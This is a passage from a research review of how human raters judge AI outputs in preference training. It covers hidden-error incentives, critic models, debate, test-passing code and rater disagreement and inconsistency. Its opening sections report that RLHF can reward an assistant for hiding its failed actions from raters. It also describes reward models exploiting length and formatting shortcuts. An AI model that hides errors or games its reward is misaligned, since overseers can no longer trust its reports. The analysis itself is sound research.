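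If only the driver appears in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have tried to go further, failed and hidden the error, which is worth 1 − 10 = −9. A trusting rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% values this log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. The same rater values an openly logged failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so the assistant gets a higher rating by hiding the failure.

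| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 |
| Tries the second program and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second program and hides any error | 1 | 5 |

Training rewards hiding errors because that looks best to the rater, although logging them is better. If the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, logging would look best and training would reward it instead.

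Raters can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant turns on long, detailed messages, which the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that no log entry means nothing was installed, training favours the long messages.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, at least one of these two problems must appear, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. Compared with a truly best policy that does not look best, the best-looking policy must lead the rater to overestimate its results more, give up real value so that the rater underestimates them less, or do both. The result also covers DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

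A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for the rater's limited view. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for this limited view found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. But even that knowledge may not be enough. In the driver example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the developer can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the rater's comparisons. A reward function could give a huge value to success with errors hidden, lower the value of success without hiding to keep the average the same, and still fit every choice the rater made.

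The model assumes one rater with fixed values who weighs the possibilities sensibly, apart from some random error. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

### Help for the judge

The most direct way to help raters is to show them what they are missing, as OpenAI did when it added depth lines for the raters of the robot hand. For raters who have the full text but no time to read it, several teams have tried providing written criticisms of the answer.

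Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to point out flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer passage. To test whether this helped raters, they had people write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw. Raters without help found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Those who saw up to eight of the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time, which is still less than half. The share of raters' objections that were valid hardly changed (71% with help and 73% without), so the raters with help were not simply accepting everything the model wrote.

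The benefit was less clear when raters compared two answers, which is what preference-based training requires. Saunders and colleagues took the combined verdict of five unaided raters as the truth and tested whether criticisms brought a single rater closer to it. Criticisms written by people did, but those written by the model produced small gains that could have been chance, and the team dropped the experiment. The test was also hard for a critic to pass, because if a criticism revealed a flaw that the five raters had missed, a rater who acted on it would count as wrong.

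Later results on code were stronger. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers, although the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

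CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. When people edited the model's reviews, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone but made fewer false claims.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reviewed flawless-rated answers without criticisms, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed a false criticism. Still, the gap suggests that many raters had missed real faults.

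McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on the assisted verdicts writes better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained policy worse. The programs they studied were also short, and none spanned several files.

Debate gives the judge arguments on both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate over several rounds, each arguing for one of two answers. According to McAleese and colleagues' summary, judges of QuALITY questions were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, judgements were worse when the arguments were more convincing, but the policy had no opponent.

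Other results on debate are less encouraging. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Saunders and colleagues simulated a simple debate in which a model judged an answer by the best criticism of it. They found this worse at telling honest summaries from misleading ones than having a model score the summaries directly, though they expected that larger models might do better. Most debate experiments have also used multiple-choice questions about short stories, and picking between two prepared answers is easier than deciding whether a long report is sound.

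### Code that passes its tests

Developers can test code instead of asking a rater to judge it, but a program that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has compared test results with human reviewers' judgements of the same code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and found that none could go into its project without substantial further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main functionality wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time people had taken to do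 a whole task. The sample was tiny, the reviewers did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four actual maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions from five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and most of the submissions had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They were not told who had written what.

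The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted that rate as 100%. A model would score 50% if they would merge 34% of its submissions. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The result does show that passing the tests is a weaker standard than being fit to merge.

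Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one that required a warning with exact wording that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that such tests arise because developers write them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at rejected submissions for 27 problems and found a valid submission for only one problem.

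If a policy is rewarded only for passing tests, it gains nothing from writing clear code or good documentation. Developers who want those qualities have to reward them separately, perhaps with criteria written by experts, as some do for medical answers.

Even maintainers do not apply an exact standard. They rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted, though they rated about 85% of those fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. This may be partly because they were reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks. METR also sees some personal judgement in how maintainers decide whether a nearly finished fix is good enough.

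## Everyday chat requests: the request does not say what counts as good

Many everyday prompts are underspecified, meaning they have several reasonable readings, each with a different best answer. A maintainer reviewing a fix knows which bug it is supposed to remove, but someone rating a chat answer may have only a single sentence from the user. In that case, more time or expertise won't reveal what the user wanted.

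### What the early agreement rates measured

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and careful selection doesn't seem to explain that rate. Ouyang and colleagues had chosen them partly for their agreement with OpenAI's researchers, but a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time. Contractors were also told to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so the rates leave out some of the requests most likely to divide people.

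In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported how often researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with its crowdworkers about which of two answers was better. In the data behind an early Anthropic assistant, they agreed on about 63% of some 320 pairs, where two people choosing at random would agree on half. The crowdworkers had written the prompts and picked one of two answers at every turn of the conversation, so they knew what they wanted, while the researchers had to infer it. The crowdworkers also followed their own idea of "helpful", while OpenAI's contractors had detailed instructions. Either difference could explain the lower rate, and Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor.

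More recent agreement rates are similar. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, four people judged each pair and agreed 67% of the time on average. To find out why people disagree, researchers need each rater's verdict and the text the raters saw.

### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual verdicts behind two datasets for which only pooled verdicts had been published. Most of the requests in both datasets came from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie or prefer one answer slightly or significantly. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the same data, two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field.

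The other dataset, HelpSteer2, comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia. Three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 pairs of answers, and treated a one-point difference in score as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

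The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' verdicts / average squared gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared gaps between verdicts were 73% and 61% as large as they would be if the verdicts had been paired at random.

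Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, drew up a list of ten causes, and tested the list on 50 more from each.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
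| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a risk justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is there, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

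The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why it has so many more disputes about refusals.

Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the diverging pairs, so better fact-checking would leave most of the disagreement in place. These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, agreeing only moderately on what they were (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Some raters might also have chosen differently on another day, which can't be determined from these data.

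### One request with two best answers

One HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that people use by typing commands at a command prompt that looks like "postgres=#". One answer was written in character, as a server describing itself as robust and scalable. The other included an agreement to pretend, the command prompt and the question "Now what?"

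A user who wants to practise database commands needs the second answer, while one who wants a playful introduction to what such a server does would prefer the first and might not recognise the prompt in the second. Both answers carry out the request as written, and a database expert could not say which is better without knowing who asked. Experts might well choose the second because it is familiar, and then the winning answer would depend on how many experts the developer had hired.

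The task has a good answer, the one this user wants, but the prompt doesn't contain enough information to identify it. A rater's choice is therefore partly a guess about the user.

### How reward models treat a split vote

Developers commonly combine several raters' choices into one label by majority vote. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would prefer answer A. A single randomly chosen rater picks A 60% of the time, but the majority picks A 65% of the time with three raters, 68% with five, and about 98% with 101. A reward model fitted to majority labels learns these inflated rates, so it understates disagreement more as the number of raters per pair grows.

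Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a reward model trained on pooled HelpSteer2 scores. Its predictions for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 points where most raters called a tie. Training against such a model would push a policy towards one answer in a pair that divided raters almost as hard as towards an answer that everyone preferred.

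One correction is to train on every rater's label instead of the majority label, so that a 60:40 split enters the data as 60:40. This made the models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of being chosen on average, compared with 67% for one trained on all labels. On agreed ties, the figure fell from 66% to 58%. But the gap between the two answers' scores still did not show which pairs raters disagreed about.

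A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer only one score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model can represent disagreement between people only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores, and that the gap also shrinks when everyone has a mild preference. Strong optimisation can still lead to the higher-scoring answer being chosen almost every time, even when the gap is small.

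### Predicting the spread of opinion

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version from Zhang and colleagues, the model gives answer A an average score μ_A and a spread σ_A, and does the same for B. It treats the difference between the scores as a bell curve with

- average: μ_A − μ_B
- spread: √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here ρ allows for raters who judge similar answers similarly. During training, the researchers set ρ based on the share of raters who called a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match those in the raters' verdicts.

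Suppose two answers have the same average, so a Bradley-Terry model would give each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the spread of the difference is 0.5, the distributional model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the spread is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers.

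Zhang and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model identified diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For the Bradley-Terry models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of division.

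| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved on Bradley-Terry at detecting diverging pairs by about 0.16 on each dataset. The version with averages and spreads also predicted raters' choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry did. But Bradley-Terry was slightly worse than guessing at detecting diverging pairs, and at 0.615 the distributional model still ranks a diverging pair below an agreed one 38% of the time. A developer who used it to remove diverging pairs from training would keep many of them and discard many pairs that raters agreed on.

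Spread is also harder to learn from data that record only which answer won. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the size of the spread cannot be determined from the choices alone. They add two labels to each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Only an average of 1 and a spread of about 1 fit both figures. The method outperformed other reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and in training policies. Fang and colleagues generated the extra labels with other reward models and language models, so they have not yet shown that the spreads match how much people differ about a single answer.

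### Length and formatting as shortcuts

A reward model that can't infer what the user wanted can still predict many choices from how an answer looks. The best-known example is the bias towards length, which also appeared with summaries. Singhal and colleagues studied it in 2023, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it alongside biases towards exclamation marks and bold text. Individual raters disagree about length more than about anything else in Zhang and colleagues' list, but if slightly more of them prefer detail than brevity, a model can raise its accuracy by scoring every long answer higher.

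Conflicting labels may make models more likely to learn such shortcuts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of reward models, found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models superficial cues such as text format. A very small share of biased examples can also create a strong bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs that wrongly favoured bold text (0.7% of the training data) and pairs that wrongly favoured lists (1.4%). A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the mixture preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

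Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one padded to an average of 477 words. An older model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newest models were biased against length, so padding the correct answer made them more likely to prefer the wrong one.

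Penalising length during training can also make a model worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the model's answers but also made it overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Neither of these problems appeared without the penalty. They argue that because length, confidence and other surface features are correlated in the data, a policy that can no longer gain reward from one feature shifts to another. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found too little reported evidence to rule out this shift for any of them.

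Even a perfect correction for length would not determine how long an answer should be. In one MultiPref prompt, for example, someone is choosing between a gold and a silver necklace as a gift, and they may want an answer of 50 words or 350.

### Three remedies

The table sets out what three common remedies could do about each group of causes. Researchers have tested only some of these effects.

| Cause | Asking the user | Tighter rater instructions | Personalised reward model |
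|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Removes it if the user replies | Make raters assume the same reading, perhaps the wrong one | Helps if past requests reveal the meaning |
| Verbosity, format and complexity | Removes them, at the cost of extra questions | Set a house style that some users will dislike | Removes differences that are stable |
| Aesthetic taste | Helps if users can describe their taste | Help little | Removes differences that are stable |
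| Refusals | Helps if the user's purpose matters | Remove disputes that a policy can settle | Leaves open what the developer should allow |
| Errors | No effect | Help if raters must check facts | No effect |

**Asking the user.** A clarifying question is the most direct way to resolve the ambiguity in the PostgreSQL prompt, but preference training can discourage it. Suppose 60% of users want the command prompt and 40% want the character. The right answer is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a question followed by the right answer 0.9, because asking takes the user some time. Asking is worth 0.9 on average, while always showing the command prompt is worth 0.6. But a rater who assumes the user wants the command prompt will prefer that answer (worth 1) to the question (worth 0.9). If 60% of raters assume this and the rest assume the user wants the character, the command prompt wins 60% of its comparisons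 with the question, and training favours it.

Language models used in place of human raters (LLM judges) also seem to undervalue clarifying questions. On underspecified prompts, Zhang and colleagues' judge gave replies that asked for clarification an average of 6.94 out of 10, and replies that answered several readings at once 8.48. In another benchmark, they found six underspecified prompts that one model had answered with a question, and the model lost on five of them. Six cases are very few, and the test doesn't show whether people would have judged differently. Answering several readings at once avoids the delay of asking, but it makes the reply longer, and raters disagree most often about length.

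Wang and colleagues clarified their guidelines while collecting HelpSteer2, including how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706, then to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. For verbosity, it rose from 0.342 to 0.536, then to 0.548.

Clearer guidelines account for only part of the increase. When the first three raters differed by more than two points, the team brought in two more and kept the three ratings that agreed best. This step can produce agreement where there is none, because if five people choose randomly between two answers, at least three will always agree. The team also removed raters who often disagreed with others and, at the end, about 10% of the samples. In total, they and their supplier discarded about half of all annotations. Zhang and colleagues' kappa for HelpSteer2 is much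 lower partly because they restored the discarded annotations.

Other results suggest that instructions have a modest effect. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 62% of the time when they gave a single overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but the developer, rather than each rater, then has to decide how to weigh the two. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, raters chose the five features they considered most important from a list of key features for each prompt. They still agreed on helpfulness only 70% of the time.

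Instructions can also make raters agree more without making the answers better for users. If developers told raters to treat "pretend you are" as a request for a simulation, the raters would agree on the PostgreSQL prompt, but users who wanted the character would still get the wrong answer. Developers rarely publish their instructions, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, so outsiders can seldom check for such rules.

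**Personalised reward models** score the same answer differently for different people, using their past choices or other information about them. They suit lasting tastes, such as a preference for short replies without headings. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on the idea relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers chose how people disagreed and how often. Success on such data is weak evidence that a model can learn real people's tastes from the few comparisons each person is likely to provide.

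A personalised model must also identify which of a user's tastes matter for each request. For *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, people judged whether each of 20 possible preferences was relevant in a given situation, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.463). Even a complete record of someone's tastes may not show what they want from a particular request. A programmer who always likes short answers could send the PostgreSQL prompt once to test a command and later to amuse a colleague.

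## Repeated ratings: whether a rater gives the same verdict twice

A reward model, whether for one person or a crowd, can be trained only if each rater has a preference it can learn. Developers could test this by showing raters the same answers again to see whether their verdicts change. They seldom do, so most of the evidence comes from survey research, psychology, and a few datasets in which people happened to rate the same thing twice.

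### Opinions formed while answering

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On many issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other political scientists replied that vague questions can make people with real views look inconsistent, and they estimated that the underlying views were much more stable than the answers.

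Asking raters the same question twice can't settle this dispute by itself, for the same reason that agreement rates between raters are ambiguous. If 80% of people give the same verdict twice, 60% may have a firm preference while the other 40% choose at random, or everyone may have a preference and follow it 89% of the time.

Verdicts can also change with the form of the question. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In a 1995 review, Slovic argued that people often have no existing ranking and construct a preference as they answer, from whatever seems relevant at the time. If raters do this, asking them to choose between answers could produce a different ranking than asking them to score each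 one.

One person's choices can even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, students chose repeatedly between pairs of bets from a set of five, in which each bet offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some students usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring bets, whose chances looked about the same, but the better chance when choosing between the first bet and the last. The example of the jumping robots that differed by a few centimetres works in the same way. Tversky had picked these students because they showed signs of such cycles in an earlier test, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are.

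Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that circular preferences are rare. Someone who has a consistent ranking at every moment can still appear to choose in a circle if the ranking changes between occasions. A rater who ranks three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices, so with changing rankings the three rates can't add up to more than 2. Most people's choices stayed within limits of this kind. No set of scores reproduces these rates, so a reward model has the same difficulty whether the preferences are circular or the ranking changes. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

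### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable verdicts in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from around the world talked with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, many of them on values or controversial subjects. They rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. They received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The conversation then continued with the top-scoring model, which gave two answers per turn.

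In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored very similar material twice. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of these pairs (20%). One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Only 44 of the 136 pairs were true repeats, with the same prompt, answer and model. In 71 of the others the prompts or answers differed, and in 21 identical answers came from different models. Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 true repeats and sorted them by probable cause. They classed 25 (57%), including the greeting, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending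 on what the rater had in mind. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real view that was still forming.

The 57% can't be generalized to all ratings, because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also inferred the causes from the content. They classed all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this result partly follows from their judgment that nobody could have a preference about small talk. They also didn't require the rest of the conversation to match when they selected cases, and "You're welcome" might deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

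Kirk and colleagues examined a different set of 44 cases, in which a person scored identical answers, usually from two related models replying to the same prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. People can evidently use the slider consistently when they see two identical answers together, but these cases don't show whether they would give the same score later.

### Reconciling 20% and 56%

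Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. This differs from the 20% figure because the two describe different data, not because one averages over raters and the other over pairs. The 56% appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, where the overall rate is 55%.

The larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts could supply up to about 48,000 pairs, close to the size of the pool. A rater who scores two different answers 15 points apart is not being inconsistent. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the PRISM ratings, the answers that participants chose averaged 81.7 and the rest averaged 54.1. The 56% is therefore poor evidence of instability. The 20% is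 closer to a repeat test, but it also includes pairs of non-identical answers.

### The same request in other words

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three pairs of such prompts, with 281 pairs of scores from about 100 people. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

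Raters' consistency depended heavily on the subject. When both prompts asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which is harmless public information, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one rater gave 100 to the first wording and 0 to the second. The average score also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so the wording shifted the group's verdict as well as individual ones. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains this, since the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power, and a layperson might reasonably think the first more dangerous.

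The researchers then simulated panels of five raters to see whether inconsistent people change group verdicts. When they drew the panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They did not measure consistency here with repeated ratings, however. For each rater and each type of harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within that type / variance expected from the same number of the rater's scores picked at random

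A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones of the same type will have a high value, so a high value may be a sign of good judgement. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half made the panels stricter. The researchers did not test removing a random half of the raters, which would probably flip some close verdicts too.

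### Choices swapped without notice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold a preference by misinforming them about which answer they had chosen. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's early assistant data. After some choices, Wu showed them the selected answer alone on a new page and asked why it was better. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

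Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

A rater who doesn't notice a swap may still have had a preference. To notice, they have to remember which text they chose, which is hard when the texts are unfamiliar and often similar, have no A or B label, and appear without the other answer for comparison. They also have to trust their memory over the website and be willing to complain. The participants' explanations suggest that many remembered something about their original choice. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the answer they had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. In 21% it fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Language models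 classified the explanations, and Wu checked the first round by hand.

The 21% is the most troubling result for preference data. One person chose a detailed answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the answer they had rejected, which was full of errors. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that a rater had that reason when choosing. But a reward model learns from the original click, which came before the swap, and the experiment doesn't show that this click was arbitrary. Asking participants to compare the same pairs again a week later would have tested this more directly. Wu lists such a study as future work.

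Wu also tested whether LLM judges are more reliable than human raters, using fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike the human raters, the models could reread their reasons. When Wu had them answer only "A" or "B" in the first turn, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim nearly every time.

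Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly told a model which answer it had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Developers don't normally argue with a judge after it has chosen, so this result matters mainly for judges that take part in a conversation.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

To see how much damage unreliable labels could do, Wu trained reward models on the same Anthropic data after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some pairs. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap required swapping 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, changed much less. The table shows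 the results for the smaller model.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which it disagreed with the model trained on unswapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu presents the steady accuracy as a failure to detect the damage, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this pattern. Suppose raters pick the better answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. Swapping 20% of the labels lowers that rate to

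0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 73%

which corresponds to a gap of 1. A reward model that fitted the swapped labels perfectly would thus show half the gap and still put the better answer first. When a developer trains a policy, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on drift from the starting model, so a developer could compensate by lowering β.

The models' rankings also got worse, as the last column shows. Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then judged the picks. By its scores, picking helped less as more labels were swapped, and didn't help at all at 50%, where the labels carried no information. But the models trained on swapped labels gave their own picks higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew, as in overoptimisation.

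Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model's preferences flipped on 40% of test pairs when the swapped pairs were the closest ones, and on 23% when they were the clearest. We would also expect raters to waver on close pairs, but a rater who guesses at random gets only about half of them wrong. Wu reversed every close pair, which a rater would do only with a consistent bias.

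### Which tasks can tolerate unstable verdicts

Partly random choices can still reveal raters' average preference. Suppose 40% of choices are coin tosses and 70% of the others favour answer A. Then A wins 62% of comparisons, so it still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. This applies when raters know the standard but sometimes make mistakes, as in judging backflips and short summaries. It also applies to a question like the one about Kanye West, if chance alone determines whether a rater thinks first of balance or of evasion.

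Averaging does not help when something biases most raters in the same direction, as the wording of the reactor prompts did, because more ratings only measure that bias more precisely. If raters choose between two greetings at random, their ratings should average out to a tie, but a reward model may still find a pattern in them. For example, the small model that Wu trained with half the labels swapped tended to score longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39).

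A more detailed model of raters' errors could correct for some of these influences. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. Modeling errors suits chat requests and harm ratings when raters have a view that the error distorts and the source of the error is known, such as the order of the answers or the wording of a prompt. The developer needs repeated and reworded items to estimate the errors. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-rating project would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They have not tested whether weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

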